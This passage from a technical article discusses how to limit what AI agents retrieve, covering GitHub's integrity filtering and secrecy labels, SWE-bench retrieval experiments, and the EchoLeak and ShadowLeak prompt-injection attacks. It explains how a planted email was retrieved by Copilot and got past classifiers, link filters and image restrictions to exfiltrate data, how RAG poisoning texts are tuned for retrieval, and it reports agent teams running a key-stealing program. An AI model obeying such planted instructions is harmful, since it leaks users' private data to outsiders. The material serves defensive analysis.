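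The configuration view is right about the immediate cause, since a narrower token would have prevented the leak, but GitHub's defaults made the mistake easy. The `allowed-repos` setting limits which repositories an agent may read, and by default it allows every repository the token can reach. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends the setting and shows it with the value `myorg/*`, which allows every repository the organisation owns. That value wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the private repository belonged to the same organisation as the public one. Naming the single repository or using the value `public` would have prevented the leak.

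### Filtering by trust

GitHub also offers *integrity filtering*, which hides some strangers' text from the agent while still letting it retrieve content at runtime. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the filter gives each issue, comment, pull request and commit a trust level, and removes anything below the workflow author's chosen level before the model sees it. It was among the safeguards in the June 2026 preview.

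| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other people who contribute code, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from everyone else |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

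On public repositories, the default minimum is "approved", according to GitHub's reference page. Maintainers can also raise or lower a single item's level with a label or, if they turn the feature on, an emoji reaction. A maintainer's thumbs-up can make a stranger's comment visible to the agent, and a thumbs-down can hide it. This makes the filter more flexible than the one Isbarov and colleagues tested, which checked only a pull request's author.

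The filter relies on *decentralised information flow control*, a method from computer security that attaches two labels to every piece of data and every program. The *secrecy label* records which private sources the data comes from, and the *integrity label* records how far it can be trusted. Each label is a set of tags. If sec and int stand for the two labels, agent a may read item r only when

sec(r) ⊆ sec(a) and int(r) ⊇ int(a).

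Under the first condition, the agent must have clearance for every private source behind the item. Under the second, the item must have every trust tag the agent requires. Suppose the author requires {unapproved, approved}, and a merged commit carries {unapproved, approved, merged}. The agent can read the commit because it has both required tags, but it can't read a stranger's comment that has no tags.

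A small program compares the sets without interpreting the text, so clever phrasing can't get an item past it. The comparison also doesn't depend on what the tags mean, so to add a new source, such as a company's chat system, developers only need to write code that labels its messages.

The filter also causes omissions, and the agent receives a shorter list of results with no sign that anything is missing. GitHub logs every removal and gives the total in the run summary, which helps a maintainer who suspects that the level is too strict.

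### Leaks between repositories

Hiding strangers' text doesn't protect private data if some hostile text still gets through. The README in GitLost would have passed the integrity condition easily, because everything in a private repository counts as at least "approved". Protection against the leak has to come from the secrecy labels, and from a second rule, which covers writing. Agent a may write to r only when

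sec(r) ⊇ sec(a) and int(r) ⊆ int(a).

In GitLost, the agent had clearance for a private repository, so sec(a) = {private}. The public issue had no secrecy tags, so sec(r) = ∅. Because ∅ doesn't contain {private}, the rule would have blocked the comment regardless of the model's output.

The rule would also have blocked every harmless public comment by that agent, because it depends on what the agent's label says the agent may read, even if the agent never opens a private file. To let the agent comment in public, the workflow's author would have to remove its access to the private repository. A designer who follows Willison's advice about the lethal trifecta faces much the same choice.

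When GitHub Next described the filter, it warned that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", and the product tracked secrecy labels but didn't enforce them. This has since changed, at least in part. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, added a setting called `private-to-public-flows`, which workflow authors can use to switch off two restrictions. One, judging by its name, confines the agent to public repositories, and the other checks who can see the place the agent is writing to. The opt-out implies that GitHub now applies these restrictions by default, at least in some workflows.

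GitHub merged this change six days after Noma's publication. The publication may not have prompted it, because the specification for the product's tool gateway already included both restrictions. Levi's test was done before the change, so it doesn't show whether the same attack would still work.

According to Rojas, the finished product from October adds *enclaves*, which are meant to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the product's protections don't cover jobs that authors write themselves or workflows that give the agent write permission directly. DeterministicOps encourages authors to write their own jobs, for example to format and send a review, so those jobs need their own checks.

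### Triage of strangers' reports

Integrity filtering suits agents that can work from trusted text. An agent that updates documentation, for instance, may need only merged code and maintainers' comments. A triage agent is harder to protect because most of the reports it must read come from strangers, and at the default level it can't fetch those reports.

For triage, GitHub Next suggests the level "unapproved", which excludes first-time and anonymous users but admits regular contributors. In many projects this would still hide most bug reports from the agent. GitHub counts users as contributors only if the project has accepted their code, so a user who has filed ten excellent reports but contributed no code is at the level "none". Lowering the minimum to "none" lets the agent read that user's reports, but also everything else that strangers have written in the repositories it can reach, except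 posts from blocked accounts. Maintainers could instead label each report as safe, but then they would have to read every report before the triage agent did.

With prefetch, code can pass one stranger's report to the model without exposing it to all the others. The two methods also work together. Code copies the new issue from the event payload, and the agent can then search for more, but only among items at the level "approved" or above. For issue 412, the invented report about PDF export that mentions issue 388, the options compare like this:

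| Arrangement | Issue 412 | Issue 388, by another stranger | Maintainers' documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, minimum "approved" | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
| Retrieval, minimum "none" | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Prefetch only | In the prompt | Only if code fetches it | Only if code fetches it |
| Prefetched issue, then retrieval at "approved" | In the prompt | Hidden unless a maintainer approves it | Readable |

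Prefetch alone is enough for an agent that only chooses labels. If the agent also has to explain a problem or suggest a fix, the combination in the last row looks better, provided the agent's token covers only public repositories. The person who opened the issue can still try to mislead the agent, but other strangers can't leave text for it to find. The agent would be poor at spotting duplicates, since most earlier reports also come from strangers. Maintainers could improve this over time by giving a thumbs-up to the clearest report of each bug.

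When a workflow sets a minimum level, GitHub also filters the queries that scripts make before the agent starts. A script that asks GitHub for the new issue would therefore get nothing back if a stranger wrote it, but a script can copy the text from the payload without a query. The filter for scripts also doesn't apply the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval labels. If maintainers block a collaborator's stolen account, the agent's own searches will exclude that account's comments, but a script may still save them to a file for the agent to read.

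Approvals can also go out of date, as they can with Claude Code Action. The author of a pull request can change its title and description even after it is merged. GitHub's rules for computing trust levels include no check for later edits, so a cautious workflow author would have to add a time filter.

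## SWE-bench: bug reports that point elsewhere and files chosen in advance

A triage agent can often work from one issue and a few pages of documentation. An agent that fixes bugs also needs the right parts of the program, and sometimes a log or discussion that the report links to but doesn't include. Tests can show whether a fix works, so it is easier to measure how much closed inputs hurt this agent's performance than a triage agent's.

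*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark of 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives a model the text of an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, and the project's code from before developers resolved the issue. The model writes a change to the code, and a program applies it and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. The model solves the task only if every such test now passes and the tests that passed before still do.

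The average SWE-bench task has a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the developers' fix edits 1.7 files and 33 lines. Even if the bug report contains every fact the model needs, the model or a separate search step still has to find the lines to change.

### Key facts behind a link

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. According to SWE-bench's website, its creators removed every task whose report contained an image, an external link, or a reference to another issue, a pull request or a commit. They also removed very short reports and fixes that edit more than one file, then sampled from the rest. Lite reports therefore can't begin a reference chain. The website doesn't give the number of tasks each rule removed, so Lite's size can't be used to estimate how many reports point elsewhere.

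*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often benchmark reports provide key information, such as an error message, only through an external link. The study re-examined the judgements of annotators who had checked whether the reports contained enough information, and removed reports that had this problem but had been accepted. It removed 34 of 1,110 reports from Python projects (about 3 per cent) and 136 of 2,043 from projects in seven other languages (about 7 per cent). These counts include some reports on which the two reviewers disagreed, but exclude reports that the annotators had already rejected as unclear, some of which may also have depended on a link.

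The annotators were working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people for clarity and fair tests, and on a similar multilingual benchmark. For Verified, OpenAI told them not to open external links or read the discussion below the issue. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives good reasons for excluding links from a benchmark, since a linked page might reveal the solution or change between runs. But excluding them also removes the cases in which a closed agent would do worst. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks requiring outside knowledge, notes that most successors to SWE-bench Verified still assume that the repository contains the main material. Scores on these benchmarks therefore reflect how well files are chosen more than the effect of missing links.

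A prefetch that copies only an issue's text also leaves out screenshots, which GitHub stores as links. Jimenez and colleagues found images in 2 per cent of all SWE-bench reports, but in 32 per cent of those for Matplotlib, a charting library.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, read all 300 reports in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10 per cent lacked information critical to solving the problem, although none of them had links to follow. Retrieving linked pages wouldn't help there, so the agent or a maintainer would have to ask the person who reported the bug.

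### How often issues refer to other items

References between issues are common, though most reports can do without them. *How are Issue Units Linked?*, by Li, Ren and colleagues, covers 2.3 million issues and pull requests from Python projects on GitHub. *Within-Ecosystem Issue Linking*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, covers closed issues in Rails, a framework for building websites, and in 943 related projects. *Beyond Duplicates* (2022) covers fifteen public collections of issues in Jira, a program many companies use to track their work.

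| Study | Items examined | Items that link to others | Links that leave the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,337,651 issues and pull requests | 27.5% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 284,087 closed issues | 24.8% | 17% |
| *Beyond Duplicates* | Issues in 15 Jira collections | About 35% on average | About 10% on average |

In a sample of 1,384 links, Li and colleagues found that people add them when one item depends on another, duplicates it, relates to it, cites it for information, fixes it or improves on it. Among links that developers added simply as references, 63 per cent led to earlier comments or discussions with additional information. An agent that ignores every link will therefore sometimes miss useful information.

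An agent that follows every link will also read a lot that doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues studied 119 linked issues in detail. In 25 per cent of them, developers got useful information from the link and fixed the problem. In 34 per cent, the link gave no obvious help. In another 21 per cent, the bug was in a different project, and the developers either helped to fix it or left it to that project's maintainers.

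People add many of these links in comments after the issue opens, so an agent that starts when it opens can't follow them. Li and colleagues found that developers took more than a day to mark 41 per cent of duplicates, and more than ten days to mark 28 per cent. An agent that starts a week later has more links to follow, but more people have had a chance to add text.

Pull requests tend to point to other items more often than issues do, which makes sense because a proposed fix normally cites the problem it solves. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) counted 17,512 references in nf-core, a group of projects for analysing scientific data. Pull requests contained 13,620 of the references to issues and other pull requests, while issues contained 2,977. An agent that reviews code is therefore more likely to need a reference chain than one that labels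 new issues.

### Letting code follow the links

Suppose every item cites four others, none of them twice. Code that follows links to depth d collects the original item and

4 + 4² + … + 4ᵈ

others. That makes 5 items in total at depth one, 21 at depth two and 85 at depth three. At 195 words each, the average length of a report in SWE-bench, 85 items come to about 16,600 words, even without their comments.

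If one reference in four is useful, roughly as in Zhang and colleagues' sample, and useful items can be reached only through other useful items, then only four of the 85 items are useful.

Four references per item is more than usual. The items that Li and colleagues collected contain only 0.41 links each on average, counting those with none, so most chains end quickly. But a few items have a great many links. de Souza, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Software Development Work Patterns with PR-Issue Graph Topologies*, found this pattern in all 56 projects they studied. In one project, Dubbo, a bot opens an issue every week that links to all the pull requests merged that week. If a bug report cites one of these issues, code that follows links to depth two collects all of those pull requests.

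A limit on depth is therefore not enough. For a public project, a bounded procedure could look like this:

1. Copy the new issue from the event payload and extract the issue numbers and web addresses.
2. Keep only addresses on a short list of allowed hosts, such as GitHub and the project's documentation site.
3. On GitHub, keep only items from the same repository.
4. Fetch the remaining items and repeat the process for their references, down to depth two.
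5. Stop after 20 items, and cut any item after 2,000 words.
6. Drop anything that someone wrote or edited after the triggering event.
7. Save a list of what the limits removed, so that the agent and the maintainers can see what is missing.

If the list from the last step shows that the code skipped a crash log, the agent can ask the reporter to paste the relevant lines into the issue instead of guessing.

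Each limit loses something, and none of them keeps out strangers' text altogether:

| Limit | What it can lose | What an outsider could still have written |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed hosts | Crash logs and forum posts on other sites | Anything that the allowed sites let the public post |
| Same repository | The original report of a bug in another project | Issues, comments and proposed changes in this repository |
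| Depth of two | A web page cited by a fix that an older issue cites | Every item in a short chain prepared in advance |
| 20 items | Important links near the end of a long list | The first 20 items, because the writer chooses their order |
| 2,000 words per item | The end of a log, which may contain the error | The beginning of the item |
| Snapshot | Later corrections and newly posted fixes | Text planted before the event |

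The same-repository rule removes about 15 per cent of the links in Li and colleagues' data, including some very important ones that show the bug belongs to another project. The rule also gives little protection, because anyone can open an issue in most public repositories. An attacker could put hostile text in one issue and cite it in a second, harmless-looking one, and the code would add both to the prompt.

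To exclude text from passers-by, the code could fetch only the title and body of each cited issue, without the comments. But the comment that explains a bug may be the most useful part. *Which Link Should I Look At First?* (Trakoolgerntong, Thienmee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request from Bootstrap, a toolkit for designing websites, that contains 59 links. Most lead to previews and documentation. The two that matter, the 50th and 51st, lead to an issue in which a comment explains both the problem and the solution. Code that stopped after 20 links would never reach that issue, and if it skipped comments it would miss the explanation anyway.

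Such long lists are rare. In the 486,423 pull requests that Trakoolgerntong and colleagues analysed, the average description had 4.69 links and the longest 1,571, but the median was one. They trained a program to rank the links in long lists by features such as shared words and whether the link stays within the repository. Ranking before applying the limit should reduce omissions. It doesn't make the result more trustworthy, because a stranger who writes a linked page can raise its rank by copying words from the description.

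Filtering the cited items by trust, as GitHub's integrity filter does, would be stronger protection, but the agent would then miss most cited bug reports. The time limit is also harder to apply outside GitHub, because an ordinary web page often has no edit history and its owner can change it just before the code fetches it.

### Files chosen by keyword search

The original SWE-bench experiment from 2023 tested the simplest kind of prefetch for code. Jimenez and colleagues ranked files with BM25, a standard keyword search method that scores each file by the words it shares with the bug report and gives more weight to rare words. They then put as many of the top files into the prompt as would fit. The models had no tools and had to write the fix from the prompt alone.

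To measure the search, the researchers treated the files that the developers' fix edited as the needed ones. The *recall* for an event is then

|P(e) ∩ N(e)| / |N(e)|,

the share of needed files that the prefetch includes. They tried three limits on the length of the prompt, measured in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

| Limit | Average recall | Tasks with every needed file | Fixed by Claude 2 | Fixed by SWE-Llama 13b |
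|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 26.1% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 39.8% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 45.9% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

A longer prompt included more of the needed files, but the models fixed fewer bugs, evidently because the extra text did more harm than the extra files did good. If Claude 2 succeeded only when it had every needed file, its success rate on tasks where it had them all fell from 7.5 per cent at the shortest prompt limit to 2.7 per cent at the longest.

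Jimenez and colleagues explain this by the models' difficulty in finding the faulty code among everything else, and a second experiment supports their explanation. They gave the models only the files that the developers had edited (the "oracle" setting), and Claude 2 fixed 4.8 per cent. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and the 15 lines before and after them, it fixed 5.9 per cent. Claude 2 did better with less text even though all the removed text came from files that the developers had edited.

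No real prefetch could select files this way, because it would have to know the fix in advance. The edited files are also an imperfect stand-in for N(e). To understand the bug, a developer may need to read a file that the fix doesn't change, so the oracle setting can also omit necessary files.

Keyword search also depends on the report and the code using the same words, but a report may describe a broken button when the fault is in the code that stores dates. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which the needed file, either a test or the source of a failure that appears elsewhere, doesn't resemble the query. Searching by meaning can miss such files too.

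### A search with a fixed order

Xia and colleagues designed Agentless in 2024 as an alternative to agents that choose their own next step. Agents of that time could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, and the researchers argued that an early mistake could easily affect everything after it. Agentless instead takes the same steps for every report:

1. The model sees the report and the names of all files and folders, and lists the files that most likely need changes. A similarity search adds more.
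2. It sees an outline of those files and picks the relevant classes and functions, which are named sections of code.
3. It reads the full code of those sections and picks the places to edit.
4. It writes several possible fixes, and also tests that try to reproduce the bug.
5. Ordinary code runs the tests and uses the results to select one fix.

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32 per cent) at about $0.70 each. This was the best result among open-source systems at the time, including agents that searched freely. Searching freely was therefore not clearly an advantage for the models of 2024.

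*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Agentless later reached 40.7 per cent on Lite and 50.8 per cent on Verified. PatchPilot, which extends Agentless with a better method for reproducing bugs, reached 64.6 per cent on Verified. The approach continued to improve, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from newer models.

Agentless follows fixed steps, but the model's answer at each step determines what it reads at the next. The first three steps work much like a database's reconnaissance pass, which finds out what to load before the main work begins. Unlike keyword search, they let the model discard a file after seeing its outline, which avoids loading much of the irrelevant code. But once the model starts writing the fix, it can't go back and open a file it overlooked.

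### Twelve snippets for current models

Current models handle long prompts much better than Claude 2 did, but a fixed selection of code can still limit how well they perform. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models a bug report from SWE-bench Verified and twelve code snippets that a search program had selected. The models had no tools and only one attempt.

The researchers compared two ways to choose the twelve snippets. One allowed a single snippet per file, so the selection covered about twelve files. The other allowed several snippets from the same file, so the selection usually covered only about five.

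| | One snippet per file | Several snippets per file |
|---|---|---|
| Selections that include a needed file | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| Fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| Fixed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.0% | 19.2% |
| Fixed by Qwen3.6-27B | 9.2% | 12.8% |

As in 2023, the selection that found more of the needed files led to fewer fixes. A much longer prompt can't be the reason this time, because both selections contained twelve snippets and the more successful one was slightly longer. A more likely reason is that a snippet from the right file often doesn't contain the lines that need changing. The broad selection may therefore have missed more of the needed lines, even though it found more of the needed files.

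The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that a missing file wasn't the main cause of failure. With several snippets per file, 19.4 per cent of selections contained no needed file, but the model failed on 53.2 per cent of tasks. So it failed on at least 33.8 per cent of all tasks even though the prompt contained part of a needed file.

But when Adkins and Trapaidze used BM25 instead, the broad selection did better by 3.2 percentage points. In a test with four programming languages, several snippets per file led by 2.6 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment changed the number of files and the amount of code from each file at the same time, so it can't separate the harm of irrelevant files from the benefit of seeing more of the right one.

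In another test, the agent received the same kinds of selection but could also open any file in the repository. It had no search tool and at most ten turns. The researchers detected no difference between the two selections, although they had enough tasks to detect a difference of the expected size. The simplest explanation is that an agent that can open the rest of a file doesn't depend on which snippets it was given.

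### How much does excess still hurt?

Several studies that Adkins and Trapaidze review suggest that irrelevant text remains a problem. A 2025 study found that splitting a prompt of the same total length among more documents lowered accuracy on questions by up to about 20 per cent. A 2026 study found that long contexts frequently made automated bug fixing worse, including with a fairly recent coding model. ContextBench, also from 2026, compared whole systems and found that a balanced selection of files worked better than trying to find every needed file. This is weaker evidence because the systems also differed in other ways.

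DeepDiscovery, another system from 2026, supports the opposite conclusion. It gathers more of the code related to a bug by following connections within the program, and it raised the share of Verified tasks solved from 70.4 to 78.6 per cent. All the methods in that comparison found 84 to 92 per cent of the needed files. Only about one in ten of the files they retrieved was needed, but this excess was evidently tolerable.

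Adkins and Trapaidze attribute the difference mainly to space. DeepDiscovery could use tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so adding a file didn't displace another. When there are twelve places for snippets, each irrelevant snippet takes the place of a useful one. This suggests that extra material now does most harm when it displaces useful material, though the studies of long prompts show that it can also do some harm by itself.

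### Better models or better search?

The share of bugs that models fix has risen enormously since 2023, partly because models have improved a great deal even without searching for files themselves. When Jimenez and colleagues later gave Claude 3 Opus the files that BM25 had selected, it fixed 3.79 per cent of the full benchmark, against 1.97 per cent for Claude 2 with the same method. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 46.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified from twelve snippets.

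Verified is a cleaner set of tasks than the full benchmark, and the search program in the 2026 study was better than BM25. But better file selection can explain only a small part of the rise, because Claude 2 fixed just 5.9 per cent even when it received almost exactly the lines that needed editing. Most of the improvement must come from the models. Some of that improvement may come from remembering fixes, because all the original bugs date from 2023 or earlier and newer models may have seen the published fixes in training.

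To measure the effect of search, one would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a fixed selection and once with freedom to look around. None of these studies does quite that:

- SWE-bench's "bash-only" leaderboard gives every model the same simple agent program. It compares models fairly, but doesn't show how they would do without the agent.
- *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, includes both preselected files and an agent. But the two settings also place different restrictions on the model's answer.
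- Adkins and Trapaidze tested an agent that could open files, but warn against comparing its success rate with that of the models without tools.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides the closest comparison. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained on records of agents' successful bug fixes, solved 66.2 per cent of Verified. Without tools, the larger Qwen3.6-27B solved 12.8 per cent from its twelve snippets, and the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.8 per cent.

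| Model | How it gets its material | Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Twelve snippets, no tools | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Twelve snippets, no tools | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training | Works as an agent | 66.2% |

The gap in favour of agents is large, but not all of it comes from search. The small model was specially trained for this kind of task, while Qwen3.6-27B often ran out of space before it gave an answer. An agent can normally also run the tests, see an error and correct its fix, which might help as much as reading more files. The comparison supports working in steps with tools over answering once from a fixed prompt, but it doesn't show how much each tool contributes.

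### Searching within a closed copy

An agent can have most of these advantages without open inputs. In SWE-bench, ordinary code can download the entire repository at one fixed commit before the model starts. If P(e) consists of the report and that copy, an agent that searches and opens files only within the copy satisfies R(e) ⊆ P(e). The model chooses what enters its context, but only from what the code gathered.

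Keeping the whole repository on disk instead of in the prompt does little harm, because the agent reads only the files it opens. The poor results of fixed selections are therefore evidence against deciding in advance which files enter the prompt, but much weaker evidence against deciding what the agent can access.

An agent that works from a bug report and a copy of the repository needs a machine without general network access, and the copy must contain no secrets. The report can still contain hostile text. The repository is less likely to, because maintainers have accepted everything in it, though it may include sample data or documents that nobody read closely. Searching the code therefore exposes the agent to text from far fewer strangers than following the report's links would.

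The copy doesn't help with a crash log on another site or an explanation in an older issue. Code could fetch some of these with the bounded procedure for links and save them next to the repository, so the agent opens them only if it needs them. It could also include the source code of the libraries the project uses. This would help with some bugs that turn out to be in one of those libraries, although the agent could only diagnose the fault or work around it, and the library's maintainers would have to fix it.

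## EchoLeak: an attacker who enters only through retrieval

An agent that searches a fixed copy of a repository mostly reads text that maintainers have accepted, but anyone who knows an email address can add text to its mailbox. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes and the organisation's files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use this search to steal data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

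Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attack only required an employee to ask Copilot a question for which its search ranked the attacker's email highly. The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything. The employee's question was therefore the triggering event, and it contained nothing hostile. The attacker couldn't start a run, because Copilot answers only people inside the organisation. In the attacks on GitHub agents, by contrast, the hostile text arrived with the event or was attached to the issue or pull request behind it.

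### How a search result enters the prompt

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, which means searching a collection for text related to a question and giving that text to the model along with the question. A typical system works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, code splits the documents into passages.
2. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
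3. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too.
4. Code ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's.
5. Code adds the top few passages to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

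Suppose an employee asks how much leave new staff get, and the system adds the top three passages to the prompt. With invented scores, the ranking might be:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave policy | 0.82 | Yes |
| Staff handbook | 0.78 | Yes |
| Outsider's email | 0.74 | Yes |
| Note about this year's changes to leave | 0.71 | No |

The outsider's email replaces the note in the prompt, so the answer may be out of date even if the model ignores any instructions in the email.

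Copilot's real search is more complicated. According to Microsoft, it combines vectors, keyword matching and information about the user's contacts. Administrators can exclude some shared sites from the index but can't turn the index off.

### Which arrangement is this?

Ordinary code does the fetching here, and the language model that writes the answer needn't request anything. But an attacker can influence what the code fetches by choosing what to write. Let E be the embedding model, q the question, x the planted passage and k the number of passages that fit in the prompt. The planted passage gets in when

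sim(E(q), E(x)) > τ,

where τ is the score of the k-th best genuine passage. The user chooses q and the attacker chooses x.

EchoLeak belongs with the open arrangement because similarity search counts as runtime retrieval, although the embedding model steers the retrieval and one search may be enough. It resembles the second of the four arrangements, a payload plus fixed queries, in that the same code runs for every question.

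A stranger can put text into a list of recent issues by opening one, but the next twenty issues will push that issue out. An attacker's email, by contrast, can stay in a mailbox for months until somebody asks a question that matches it.

Aim's researchers didn't know what an employee would ask or which embedding model Copilot used. They wrote a long email that covered many workplace subjects, so that different passages would match different questions. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

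### How data could leave

The search could place the outsider's email and private company documents in the same prompt. The email instructed the model to put the most sensitive information in that prompt into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser would automatically request the image, sending the information to that server.

Microsoft had three defences against this, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier looked for hostile instructions but missed those that seemed meant for the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites but didn't recognise every way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could forward requests to another site. The email also kept Copilot from citing it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason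 to suspect it.

Accounts differ on whether the email made Copilot search for more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the assistant retrieving data beyond the email, and Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it "digging into internal files". Ravia claims more narrowly that the attack could leak anything already in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question. That would be enough for a serious leak even if the model made no extra requests.

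Willison (2025) called EchoLeak another case of the lethal trifecta. Retrieval brought in both the private data and the untrusted text, and the image provided a way to send the data out.

### What Microsoft fixed

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had finished. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft had changed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

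The advisory's text, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), calls the flaw "fully mitigated" but doesn't explain the fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic analysis of public information, reports that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft (2025) described its general approach in July 2025. It assumes that some injections will get past its classifiers, so it also uses ordinary code to block known ways of sending data out, including untrusted images and links.

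Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" three days after the disclosure. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, though some later descriptions can suggest otherwise. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), for example, lists it among occasions when an attacker used this route.

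Blocking one way of sending data out doesn't stop hostile text from getting in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent sent the data from the service's own servers, so restrictions in the user's browser wouldn't have helped. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

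### How often does a search find a planted document?

In the best-known early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of the questions. The test favoured the attacker, who knew each question in advance and could plant enough texts to fill all five places for retrieved texts in the prompt.

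*PoisonedRAG* also aimed to produce false answers, not to steal data. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such attacks, calls this corpus poisoning and distinguishes it from prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions. Both attacks work only if the search retrieves the planted text.

Planting false facts is also difficult because a text written for one question may not affect the answer to a related one, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out. The paper therefore also tests texts that state the false claim more generally, so that they can affect the answers to several questions.

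More recent experiments often plant only one document per question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on eleven public collections, with 100 questions for each. They compared ordinary hostile text with hostile text that included a few extra words, which a program had added to bring the text's vector closer to the question's. *CiteShade* (2026) used a much smaller collection and compared one-sentence texts with longer ones written by a language model.

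| Experiment | Documents searched | Planted per question | Planted text in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, ordinary text | 26,000 to 8.8 million | 1 | Never |
| Chang and colleagues, adjusted text | 26,000 to 8.8 million | 1 | Nearly always in seven collections; typically over 80% in harder ones |
| *CiteShade*, one sentence | About 500 | 1 | 26–39% |
| *CiteShade*, written by a model | About 500 | 1 | 97% |

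*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found similar rates for another attack, whose planted documents reached the top five results in 94 to 100 per cent of cases across three sets of questions and two search models.

A careless attacker's text may therefore never reach the language model, but an attacker who prepares the text for a known question will usually get it retrieved. This preparation cost Chang and colleagues as little as $0.21 per question on a commercial embedding service.

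They found that a collection's vulnerability depended on how closely its genuine documents matched the question, which is the threshold τ in the inequality above, and had no connection to the collection's size. In a medical collection where the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average, the attack never failed. In a large collection of web passages, that average was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed.

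*SilentRetrieval* (2026), which planted one document for each of 3,452 questions, did find that success fell as the collection grew. The two results are compatible, because added documents on the same subjects compete with the planted text, while even a huge collection on other subjects may compete with it very little. A company with few documents on a subject is probably easier to attack through a question about that subject, however large its archive.

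People may not notice the planted documents either. In the same study, ten annotators flagged 14.7 per cent of *SilentRetrieval*'s documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7 per cent of those made with the *PoisonedRAG* method.

These rates may not apply to Copilot, for two reasons. Chang and colleagues didn't test searches that combine vectors with keywords, as Copilot does, or systems that rank the results a second time. Their adjusted texts also worked less reliably when the attacker had prepared them for a different embedding model than the one the search used, and the rate fell to 10 per cent in the worst case they describe.

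### From retrieval to harm

Chang and colleagues also tested an email assistant on the Enron emails, a public archive of the energy company's messages. A language model wrote ten questions based on one mailbox owner's past emails, and the researchers planted one hostile email for each question. The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the best adjusted emails still reached the top five search results at least 98 per cent of the time.

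Retrieval didn't always lead to harm. One attack tried to make the assistant run a program that would steal the user's private access keys. A single agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran it in only 2 to 4 per cent of tests, but a team of agents using the same model ran it in 72 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest this happened because the agent responsible for running code saw only a request from a teammate, not the suspicious email it came from. Current models may behave differently.

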